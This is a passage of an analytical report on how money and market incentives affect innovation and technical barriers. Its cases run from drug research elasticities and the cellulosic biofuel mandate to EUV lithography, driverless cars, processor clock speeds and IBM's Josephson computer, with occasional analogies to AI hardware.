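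Filson and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2025 and concluded that the long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue typically lies between 0.25 and 1.5. All the studies they reviewed found a positive effect, but they consider even the credible ones open to reasonable doubt. They also caution that no single elasticity suits every case, because the response varies with the size of the change and the time allowed.

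The lower estimates are probably the better guide to a boom across a whole industry. Research on one category of drugs can grow by taking researchers from other categories, which isn't possible when the whole industry expands at once. AI laboratories can still recruit from other fields, so their response may be somewhat higher. In the earlier model of the success rate, an elasticity of 0.23 corresponds to a return to effort, β, of about 0.19, close to the less favourable of the two values tried there.

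### Why extra research yields less

Dubois and colleagues suggest that the low elasticity they found may reflect the rising cost of regulatory approval and a shrinking supply of easy discoveries. Myers and Pauly (2019), in *Endogenous productivity of demand-induced R&D*, studied the falling productivity of drug research. The average cost of bringing a new drug to market rose nearly sixfold between the 1980s and the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Critics have blamed stricter regulation, poor laboratory methods and a shortage of easy ideas.

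Myers and Pauly borrow an explanation from David Ricardo, the early nineteenth-century economist. When demand for grain rises, farmers start to cultivate poorer soil, so the average yield falls even though nobody is farming worse. Similarly, when the drug market grows, companies find it worth paying for projects they would once have rejected, so the cost per drug can rise even if every company invests sensibly.

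They modeled drug research with an equation of the same form as the one for the success rate, N = αR^β, where N is the number of approved drugs with new active ingredients and R is research spending. α corresponds to technical opportunity, and β is again the return to effort. They used Acemoglu and Linn's demographic measure to isolate the spending caused by demand. Between 1985 and 2013, β stayed stable but α fell significantly. Growth in demand could account for between about a third and nearly all of the growth in research spending since 1980.

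The response of new drugs to market size also remained stable, which Myers and Pauly take as evidence that managers had not become worse at choosing where to invest. This makes a shortage of good ideas more plausible but doesn't prove it, because stricter regulation could also lower α. Myers and Pauly also lacked spending figures for each class of drug after 2000, because industry reporting had changed, so they predicted them by assuming that companies still responded to demand as before.

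### Energy, cotton and wind

Studies of other industries often use a change in the price of an input, which is closer to the situation of a company that wants to economise on compute. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp compared energy prices with the share of American patents that went to energy technologies from 1970 to 1994, a period that included the oil shocks. He found a long-run elasticity of about 0.35, which would mean 2.2 times as much patenting for a tenfold rise in price, if the relationship held that far.

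Popp also estimated how useful existing knowledge was to inventors, based on how often later patents cited earlier ones. Patenting was higher when that knowledge was more useful, as well as when energy prices were higher. This supports the idea that opportunity affects innovation separately from the reward.

Products changed as well as patents. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins (1999) of air conditioners sold at Sears, the American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, a typical model became much cheaper but hardly more energy-efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, its cost changed little while its efficiency improved considerably. Newell and his co-authors attribute the change to higher energy prices, which redirected engineers' work from cutting costs to improving efficiency.

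The American Civil War provided a sharper test because it interrupted the supply of a particular material. British mills relied on cotton from the American South until the Union blockade cut off most of it. They turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres and was harder to clean and prepare. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), W. Walker Hanlon found that British patents rose for machines that dealt with these difficulties, such as gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds.

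Hanlon also found that the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful, as one would expect if the new machines had made it more useful. His study concerns the direction of invention, so it doesn't give an elasticity readily comparable with those for drugs. But it does show that inventors responded to a shortage within a few years when they could adapt familiar machines to a known problem. Chinese AI companies that have lost access to the best American chips face a comparable incentive, though their task may be harder.

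Wind power is the clearest exception. In the early 1980s, tax credits and favourable contracts in California created a market worth billions of dollars. Gregory Nemet, in *Demand-pull, Technology-push, and Government-led Incentives for Non-incremental Technical Change* (2009), looked at wind patents that later inventors cited heavily, a common sign of an important invention. The number of these patents fell steeply as the market boomed.

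Nemet considers several explanations. The industry quickly settled on one basic turbine design, which left less room for fundamentally different ones. Investors also had reason to doubt that the policies would last long enough to reward an invention that needed years of development. Public research funding was falling at the same time, which may have reduced the supply of important ideas. Because the market was not the only thing that changed, the case is weaker evidence against incentives than it first appears. Counting only heavily cited patents also leaves out the small improvements that make an established design cheaper.

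### Which projects attract the extra money

Patents give drug companies a reason to prefer projects that finish soon. Companies usually apply for a patent before testing a drug on people, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. Without extensions, a drug that takes six years after the application to test and approve has 14 years of protected sales, while one that takes 16 years has four. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams examined the consequences for cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015).

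A trial of a drug for advanced cancer can show within a few years whether the drug prolongs life, because most patients would otherwise die soon. A trial for early cancer takes much longer, and one for a preventive drug may take decades. Budish, Roin and Williams found that private companies invested disproportionately in research on cancers with short survival times. The difference was smaller for blood cancers such as leukaemia, where regulators often accept changes in the blood as evidence instead of waiting for survival data. A technical barrier may therefore last a long time because solutions are slow to test, even if the science is no harder and the potential market is large. In AI, a software change may take hours to test, while a new kind of chip takes years to design and manufacture.

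Companies also seem to favour familiar science. In *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2020) studied Medicare Part D and classified drugs by their biological target and how they acted on it. A drug counted as highly novel if no earlier drug with the same approach had reached that stage of clinical testing. One example is sofosbuvir, Gilead's successful treatment for hepatitis C.

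For 2012–2018, Medicare Part D increased the number of trials by an estimated 106% for the least novel drugs but only 14% for the most novel. For combinations of approaches, the increases were 84% for the most familiar and 14% for the newest. Novel drugs may simply take longer to develop, although the estimates draw on nearly 15 years of data from after the law passed. A larger increase in demand might also have produced a different pattern, since Part D was a modest change for an industry with about $400 billion in annual US revenue.

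In an earlier paper, *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (2014), the same three economists examined how much the new products were needed. They found that most of Part D's effect was on products for diseases that already had several treatments. They found no increase in products for rare diseases, or in those that regulators had selected for faster review.

The response may be even weaker in the research that comes before drug development. *Market Size and Research* reports no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Part D. Scientists have motives other than the eventual market, and many depend on public grants. In a January 2004 draft, Acemoglu and Linn also found no relationship between patents and the size of the American market, although they did find one between patents and the combined market of several rich countries. They suggest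 that companies may respond more to profit in later stages of research, but they could only roughly match patents to diseases.

Counts of drugs and patents are weak evidence of whether anyone has removed a barrier that had stopped a field. A fifth drug for high blood pressure counts as much as the first treatment for a previously untreatable disease. Of the 2,203 non-generic drugs in Acemoglu and Linn's published data, only 442 contained a new active ingredient, and even a new ingredient may do much the same job as an old one.

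Their method also leaves out the hardest cases. It estimates the effect of demand from how each category's approvals are spread over time, so a category with no approvals in 30 years would contribute nothing to the result, however large its potential market. Broad categories can also hide failures. For example, the number of new drugs for the nervous system could double without any of them stopping Alzheimer's disease.

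## Mandates, purchase guarantees and prizes with a stated target

Counts of new drugs and patents leave out the problems that nobody solved. But when a legislature requires a technology by a certain year, or donors promise to buy it, the target and the reward are public before anyone knows the outcome, so failures are as easy to find as successes.

A government-created market is only partly comparable to a commercial one. Politicians choose the target, which is sometimes a product that customers wouldn't otherwise buy, and later politicians can abandon it. By contrast, companies that buy AI chips want more compute regardless of the law. Governments can also create incentives that ordinary markets don't, such as a fine for every product that falls short. These cases are therefore better evidence about whether effort removes a barrier than about how much effort a commercial reward would attract.

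### The American cellulosic biofuel mandate

Most ethanol in American gasoline comes from corn starch, which breaks down easily into sugar. Cellulosic ethanol comes from tougher plant matter, such as corn stalks, grass and wood. In December 2007, Congress required oil refiners and fuel importers to use growing amounts of fuel from this tougher material. *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) gives the schedule as 100 million gallons in 2010, 3 billion in 2015 and 16 billion in 2022. A law passed two years earlier had set the requirement at 250 million gallons a year from 2013. Supporters of the larger requirement argued that plant matter was plentiful and that the conversion technology was close to being commercially proven.

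Producers earn a credit for each gallon, adjusted for its energy content, and refiners meet their quota by buying credits. Producers could also claim a tax credit of up to $1.01 a gallon. But when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects output to fall short, the law requires it to lower the quota and let refiners buy waiver credits instead of fuel. A formula makes these waiver credits cheaper when gasoline gets more expensive, and their price fell from $1.56 in 2010 to 42 cents in 2013.

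The table gives the first five years in millions of gallons, using the Congressional Research Service's figures.

| Year | Quota in the 2007 law | Quota after the EPA's cut | Liquid cellulosic fuel produced | Gas from waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 | – |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | 0 | – |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5, until a court struck it down | 0.02 | – |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
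| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 0.8 | 32.6 |

In 2011, refiners spent about $4.8 million on 4.2 million waiver credits, at $1.13 each, because nobody was making the required fuel. The jump in 2014 came mostly from methane. That July, the EPA approved new kinds of fuel, including methane from landfills and from digesters, the tanks in which microbes break down sewage or manure. Operators clean the gas and compress or liquefy it for use in trucks and buses. It qualifies because much of the rotting material is cellulose, but producing it doesn't require solving the problem of turning plant stalks into liquid fuel. The gas earned 97.5% of the credits in 2014. Cellulosic ethanol earned 728,509 credits, or one gallon for every 2,400 that the law had originally required.

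The EPA cut the quota in every year of the original schedule. For 2022, it required about 630 million gallons, 4% of the scheduled 16 billion, and nearly all of that was gas. The EPA has set the quotas itself since then, and still had to lower those for 2024 and 2025. Its *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the reduced 2025 quota as 1.21 billion credits and the 2027 quota as 1.43 billion.

Some true cellulosic ethanol now reaches the market, made from the fibre in corn kernels. Existing ethanol plants already handle the kernels, so they need little new equipment. The EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) assumes that 90% of plants will take part and that about 1% of their ethanol will count as cellulosic. On 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year, that comes to 135 million gallons, less than 1% of the 2022 target. No company in the United States has yet sustained production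 of any cellulosic fuel other than this ethanol and the gas.

### Why the fuel did not arrive

Ethanol makers need the sugars in cellulose and a related material, hemicellulose, but a tough substance called lignin encloses both. They typically loosen this structure with heat or chemicals, use enzymes to cut the cellulose into sugar, and ferment the sugar. Chemists could do this on a small scale well before 2007. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, consulted 20 experts for its report *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2016). They considered cellulosic ethanol technologically well understood but too expensive to make.

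The raw material was harder to handle at full scale than in the laboratory. Bales of corn stalks contain grit, vary in moisture and clog machinery. Three large plants opened in 2014 and 2015. The Spanish company Abengoa owned one in Kansas, and DuPont and a joint venture called POET-DSM each owned one in Iowa. None sustained output near its design capacity, and all three had stopped commercial production by 2020. Their combined capacity was about 75 million gallons a year, while meeting the 2022 target would have taken about 640 plants producing 25 million gallons each.

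Money was also short. The Congressional Research Service names technological problems and the recession as the two major causes of the shortfall. Oil prices then collapsed in late 2014, just as the first big plants were opening. The EPA (2025) explains that cheap crude oil makes biofuels less competitive, and that the American shale boom came largely after Congress had passed the law. Finance helps to explain why companies built so few plants, but it is a weaker explanation for the trouble at the plants they did build. Eight companies had received $928 million in federal grants and loan guarantees by 2015, according to a business group that the Congressional Research Service cites.

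Investors also had reason to doubt that the government would enforce the mandate. Experts told GAO that investors considered both the quotas and the tax credits unreliable and discounted them. (Similar doubts may also have discouraged new wind turbine designs in California.) When the EPA proposed to lower the 2024 quota, fuel producers and others complained that refiners who expect a waiver may delay buying credits. The EPA replied in *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025) that the law required it to lower the quota once output had fallen short.

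The waivers removed most of the pressure on refiners to develop the fuel themselves, and the waiver price limited what they would pay for it. But the EPA tried to set each reduced quota at the output it expected, so producers still had a market, and a company with a cheap process could have sold every gallon.

Other fuels grew under the same law. Waste gas earned the same credits as cellulosic ethanol and faced the same waivers, yet it grew from almost nothing to more than a billion credits a year. Production of renewable diesel, which companies make by treating fats and oils with hydrogen, also grew strongly. The EPA counted 19 active plants in 2025, averaging 248 million gallons each. Both fuels relied on processes that already worked. The comparison is imperfect because gas projects are cheaper to build and renewable diesel earned extra subsidies in California. Still, doubts about the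 policy and the state of the credit markets didn't stop investment where the technology was ready. The best explanation for cellulosic ethanol's failure is the cost of converting plant matter at scale, which policy doubts and credit market conditions made worse.

Waste gas is now limited instead by how much fuel natural-gas vehicles can use. The EPA expects supply to exceed that amount in 2026 and 2027. In California, renewable gas already meets about 97% of these vehicles' demand.

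### Catalytic converters

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbon emissions by 90% in their 1975 models, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% in their 1976 models. It banned the sale of cars that failed, with fines of up to $10,000 per car. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, said the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings.

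The catalytic converter, an exhaust device whose metal coating turns pollutants into less harmful gases, already existed. Its main weakness was that the lead in gasoline ruined the coating. Regulators could remove that obstacle by changing the fuel, and in 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. Carmakers also worked on combustion, which Johnson (2016) discusses alongside the converter in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*. Honda met the 1975 limits with an engine that needed no converter.

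The deadlines still slipped. The law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings it held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. The agency granted a delay in 1973 but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models carried converters. Congress then delayed the limits further. New cars met the original limits for hydrocarbons in 1980 and, with some exceptions, for carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the original figure became binding only in the mid-1990s. The results eventually exceeded the target. Cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026).

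Carmakers stood to gain from a delay, so their claims that the limits were impossible to meet were weak evidence. Claims in 2007 that cellulosic ethanol was nearly ready were similarly weak evidence when they came from people who hoped to sell it.

### California's zero-emission cars

In 1990, California's air-quality regulator required 2% of the cars each large manufacturer sold in the state to produce no exhaust emissions by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The fine was $5,000 for each car a manufacturer fell short. General Motors had shown a working electric prototype a few months earlier, but the lead-acid batteries in the production version, the EV1, limited its range to less than 100 miles.

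A panel of battery experts told the regulator in 1995 that better batteries wouldn't be ready in time, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. Later amendments let hybrids and very clean gasoline cars earn part of the credit towards the 10%, much as the EPA later accepted waste gas in place of liquid fuel.

The solution came from consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and years of demand from phone and laptop makers made them better and cheaper. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of laptop-style cells. Electric cars passed 10% of new sales in California in the early 2020s, nearly two decades after the original date. The rule did help at this stage, because Tesla earned income by selling surplus credits to other manufacturers. A forecaster in 1990 would have needed to watch the market for portable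 electronics, where the incentive to improve batteries had nothing to do with cars.

### A guaranteed market for vaccines

Donors can also promise to buy a product if it meets a set standard. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviewed the first large test of this idea. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for those in poor countries were in late-stage trials.

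The main barrier was production capacity. A company that builds a factory for a poor-country vaccine can't easily use it for anything else, so buyers can press for a price that doesn't cover the investment. Companies foresee this and build too little, which is a form of the appropriability problem. The scheme therefore tied the subsidy to capacity. Donors expected a need for 200 million doses a year, and a company that committed to supply 30 million a year for ten years received 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. In return, it accepted a maximum price of $3.50 a dose.

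GSK and Pfizer each made a commitment of that size in 2010 and later expanded it. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were receiving the vaccines, at more than 160 million doses a year. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, though it had also received substantial direct research funding.

It is less certain how much of this the commitment caused. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design it, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same organisation bought for poor countries without such a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison covers only one other vaccine, and *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation of the paper, recommends further checks on the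 estimates.

In 2004, Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had proposed a more ambitious use of such commitments, to encourage research on diseases like malaria, for which no vaccine existed. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows that the best design depends heavily on how far development has progressed. When the target is distant, for example, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. The pneumococcal scheme provides little evidence about whether a purchase guarantee can produce missing knowledge.

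### The longitude prize

In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. No existing clock kept accurate enough time at sea. John Harrison's fourth timekeeper achieved the required accuracy on voyages in the 1760s, while astronomers developed a rival method based on the position of the Moon. The prize officials paid Harrison £10,000 in 1765 but demanded further proof before paying the rest. He received another £8,750 only after Parliament intervened in 1773. The prize is famous partly because someone solved the problem. Google's Lunar X Prize, which offered $20 million to the first private team to land a working rover on the Moon, expired in 2018 without a winner.

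### What separated success from failure

Three conditions might explain the different results: a working product at the start, a reward that was credible to companies, and more than one technical route.

| Case | Working product at the start | Credible reward or penalty | Technical routes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccines | Yes, in late trials | Yes | Two, later three vaccines | Most of the expected need met within seven years |
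| Car emissions | Yes, given unleaded fuel | Mostly | Converters and cleaner combustion | Two of three limits met five or six years late |
| Longitude | No | Partly | Clocks and the Moon | Solved after about 50 years; no deadline |
| Zero-emission cars | A car, but no adequate battery | Until 1996 | Mainly batteries | Nearly two decades late |
| Cellulosic biofuel | Small-scale plants only | Weakly | Several | Over 99% short in 2022, excluding gas |

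Whether a working product existed matches the results best, if "working" means close to the required performance and cost. General Motors had a car that ran, and ethanol makers had a process that worked on a small scale, but neither was close to the target on both performance and cost.

Having several routes helped only when they didn't share a bottleneck. Companies tried to make cellulosic fuel by fermentation, by rapid heating and by turning plant matter into gas first, but all three methods needed a cheap and steady supply of bulky, uneven raw material. Honda's engine, by contrast, avoided the catalyst problem.

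The credibility of the reward is harder to judge separately from the technology, because it partly depends on it. No government is likely to halt car sales or fuel supplies over a target that nobody can meet. California relaxed its rule because the batteries weren't ready, and American law required the EPA to lower the biofuel quota when output fell short. A company may therefore doubt a mandate because it doubts that the industry can comply.

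Five well-known cases can't show how often such schemes succeed. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with a product close to market lobby hardest for a purchase commitment, while politicians prefer results before they leave office. Both pressures favour targets that industry has almost reached, so even a complete count of past commitments would probably overstate the chances of reaching a distant target.

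## Historical cases of well-funded technical barriers

Unlike mandates and prizes, commercial research seldom has a published target, and most accounts of it describe products that succeeded. By the 1970s, several studies of such products had concluded that market demand was the main cause of innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their conclusions invalid.

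One of their criticisms was that researchers had selected successful innovations and then looked for the causes of success. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, mention a typical result, a tally by Donald Marquis in which almost three-quarters of successful innovations began with a perceived market need and a quarter with a technical opportunity. The tally leaves out failed projects, so it can't show whether projects that start from a need are more likely to succeed. If 750 of 7,500 projects that started from a need succeeded, and 250 of 500 that started from a technical opportunity did, the successes would divide about as Marquis found, but the success rates would be 10% for need and 50% for opportunity.

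The studies also confused needs with demand. To an economist, demand is the amount people will buy at each price, but many of the studies counted almost any need a firm had noticed as demand. Every product that sells meets some need, so they were bound to find one. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that demand and the state of technology were both crucial, and objected to studying only one of them.

A fairer set of cases has to include disappointments and customers who were prepared to pay. The five cases below each had a different outcome. Firms removed one barrier after decades, removed another years late, worked around a third, gave up on a fourth and partly removed the fifth. Each attracted at least $250 million in today's money. These cases can show how money helps or fails to help, and a single failure refutes the claim that a large reward always succeeds. They can't show how often it succeeds,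 because they were chosen to include one of each outcome. We also don't know what would have happened with half the money.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must hold a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors also absorb some of it. If each reflects 70%, only 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, of the light remains after ten reflections. The source has to be very bright to make up for this loss, and achieving that brightness was the last major obstacle.

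VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, dates the first relevant experiments to 1981, when American researchers were interested in X-ray microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT thought of using the same optics to make chips. When he presented an image made this way in 1986, his audience doubted that he had produced it. Reviewers for the American government rejected a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories that year, saying nobody would ever need silicon circuits with features as small as 0.1 micrometres, a size chipmakers went below in the early 2000s.

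The reward was the chance to continue Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, on which the whole industry's sales depended. Intel approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its programme a few years later, Intel organised a group of companies that committed $250 million to keep the government laboratories working. DARPA, the American military research agency, estimated that it had spent $1 billion on advanced lithography by 2005. ASML, the Dutch company that eventually succeeded, says in *EUV lithography systems* that it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years.

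This funding didn't keep the work on schedule. The Intel group wanted a machine ready for factories in 2004. Later, manufacturers promised production machines by 2009. In 2005, a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit from a wafer printed with EUV light. ASML delivered a pre-production machine in 2010 for $120 million, compared with the $15–20 million suppliers had quoted in 2001. Nikon withdrew in 2011, leaving ASML as the only company still developing the machines. In 2012, ASML's customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC pledged about $6 billion, most of it to buy ASML shares. VerWey dates the first products with EUV-printed chips to 2019, 15 years after the Intel group's target.

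By the time the customers invested, engineers knew roughly what the source had to do. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Chipmakers wanted 250 watts of it, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, according to *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that the American company Cymer had an unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and first showed a way to reach 250 watts in 2014. Part of the solution was to hit each droplet twice, with a weak pulse that flattened it and then a strong one that vaporised it. ASML, which had bought Cymer, demonstrated 250 watts in 2017.

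In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to deep ultraviolet light. IBM and NTT backed a different X-ray method but couldn't make satisfactory masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Nikon spent years on electron beams, which never printed wafers fast enough. Meanwhile, engineers kept printing smaller features with deep ultraviolet light by exposing the same layer several times. This was slow, and ASML estimates that a chip needing nine EUV steps takes 34 with the older light. But it kept Moore's law going and made EUV less urgent.

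Customers' money helped to complete EUV lithography, but only after decades of public and private research had shown which approach was worth completing. The reward went mainly to ASML, which sold about €9 billion of EUV machines in 2023. Export controls bar Chinese companies from buying these machines, and those companies are trying to build their own.

### Driverless cars

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best entry drove a little over seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Progress on open roads seemed so fast that predictions became ambitious. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in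 commercial service by 2021, and in 2019 Tesla's Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

The potential market for self-driving cars included most of the world's taxi rides and much of its private driving. By 2022, companies had spent about $100 billion on the technology, according to a McKinsey estimate reported by Bloomberg Businessweek. Many investors got little in return. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that year, and General Motors gave up its robotaxi business in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

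The main technical problem for self-driving cars was the variety of rare events. Software that follows lanes and stops at red lights can drive for hours without a mistake, but it must also cope with a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress falling off a lorry. Engineers can't list every event like this in advance. Machine learning made it much easier to recognise objects and predict how they would move, but companies still had to find out how the cars behaved in situations missing from their data.

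It also takes a long time to show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or −ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10^−8), to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need 55 years. Companies can learn faster from simulations and minor collisions, but those are indirect evidence about deaths.

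Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Its paid rides across the United States grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. In September 2026, it added three cities, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and it has since added another. Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

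The best public figures on performance come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, its cars covered 33.3 million miles in the state. Staff helped a car remotely 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. The cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which comparable data exist.

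These services still operate under restrictions that a human driver wouldn't accept. Waymo recalled vehicles in May after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. In November, California's motor-vehicle department barred its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere until it resolves the safety problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026) says each company maps its service area in fine detail and keeps its cars inside it.

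Driverless rides aren't yet clearly cheaper either. Mynet cites a comparison in San Francisco from late 2025 and early 2026, in which an average ride cost $19.69 with Waymo, $17.47 with Uber and $15.47 with Lyft. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California last quarter. The worldwide robotaxi fleet is about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Industry has removed the barrier if the goal was a taxi that drives itself around a mapped city, and such taxis are spreading quickly. It hasn't built a car that can drive itself wherever its owner can, which many of the early predictions implied.

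### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps set by a clock, and for decades each generation of chips ran faster than the last. Intel's Pentium 4 appeared in November 2000 at up to 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion steps a second. The next month, Intel announced a smaller transistor and said it would lead to chips running at 10 GHz, on less than one volt, within five to ten years. Intel had a strong incentive to try, because faster chips helped sell computers. In 2004, its revenue was $34 billion and it spent $4.8 billion on research and development.

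The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. When engineers made a transistor 30% smaller in each direction, C fell by 30%, and they could lower V by 30% and raise f by about 43%. Power per transistor then halved. Since each transistor also took up half the area, the chip became faster without giving off more heat per square centimetre. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had set out this rule in 1974.

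By the early 2000s, the voltage could no longer fall at that pace, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. The leakage rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the switching threshold. If the voltage stays the same while everything else follows Dennard's rule, power per transistor stays constant and heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation. Chips already gave off around 100 watts per square centimetre, about ten times as much as an electric hot plate.

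Intel cancelled the planned successor to the Pentium 4 in May 2004 and a 4 GHz version of the existing chip in October. Its fastest model that year reached 3.8 GHz. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 GHz for short periods. Enthusiasts have exceeded 9 GHz by cooling processors with liquid helium, so such speeds are possible, but physics makes them impractical for a silicon chip in an ordinary computer.

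Firms worked around the problem by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores running at 80% of the original core's speed and voltage use about 1.02 times the power (2 × 0.8 × 0.8²) but can do 1.6 times the work. IBM began selling a two-core chip in 2001, and Intel and AMD brought two-core chips to desktop computers in 2005.

Extra cores speed up a program only if programmers can divide its work between them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast. Much existing software gained little at first, and programmers had to learn harder ways of writing code. The arithmetic of neural networks divides unusually well, so AI was among the fields least affected by this limit.

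### IBM's Josephson computer

Two decades before Intel's difficulties, IBM was developing a processor that would have given off hardly any heat. It relied on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. In 1962, Brian Josephson predicted that current could cross a very thin insulating gap between two superconductors without resistance. A small magnetic field or extra current can switch such a device, called a Josephson junction, to a state with resistance. Hayakawa, who led a rival Japanese effort, reports in *Josephson computer technology* (1986) that a junction used a few microwatts, about a thousandth of the power a semiconductor device used.

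IBM spent about nine years on a superconducting switch called the cryotron, then dropped it in 1965 because it couldn't manufacture complicated circuits reliably. By then, IBM researcher Juri Matisoo was experimenting with Josephson junctions, and in 1966 he reported a Josephson switch that worked in less than a billionth of a second. Faster computers would have been worth a great deal to IBM, then the dominant computer maker, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted one to break Soviet codes. Mody (2016), a historian of technology, reports that the NSA paid about a quarter of the programme's costs from late 1972. At its peak in the early 1980s, the programme employed around 125 people and cost $20 million a year. IEEE Spectrum's *Will the NSA Finally Build Its Superconducting Spy Computer?* gives the total cost as about $250 million in today's dollars.

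In 1980, an internal study estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel the programme. One of the three, the engineer Joseph Logue, argued that bad management had made it impossible to judge the technology, and IBM gave him two years to find out. (Mody notes that most veterans of the programme reject that criticism, though they admit that basic design choices stayed open for a long time.)

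His team solved one of the two main remaining problems. Critics had doubted that anyone could make such thin insulating layers precisely enough for a computer, until a new production line showed that it was possible (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012, *Superconductivity at IBM*). But nobody at IBM managed to design a dependable cache, the small, fast memory that a processor needs close by. Some junctions also failed to reset between clock steps, and the risk grew as the clock ran faster. This seemed to limit the computer to about a billion steps a second.

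IBM ended the programme on 23 September 1983. By then, it expected Josephson chips to be only about three times as fast as silicon even if the memory worked, and it expected that lead to shrink. If silicon's speed doubled every three years, a threefold lead would disappear in less than five years unless Josephson chips improved too. Japanese laboratories continued and by 1988 had a working memory of about 4,000 bits. Gallagher and colleagues point out that IBM already had a slightly larger silicon cache that was very fast and worked at room temperature.

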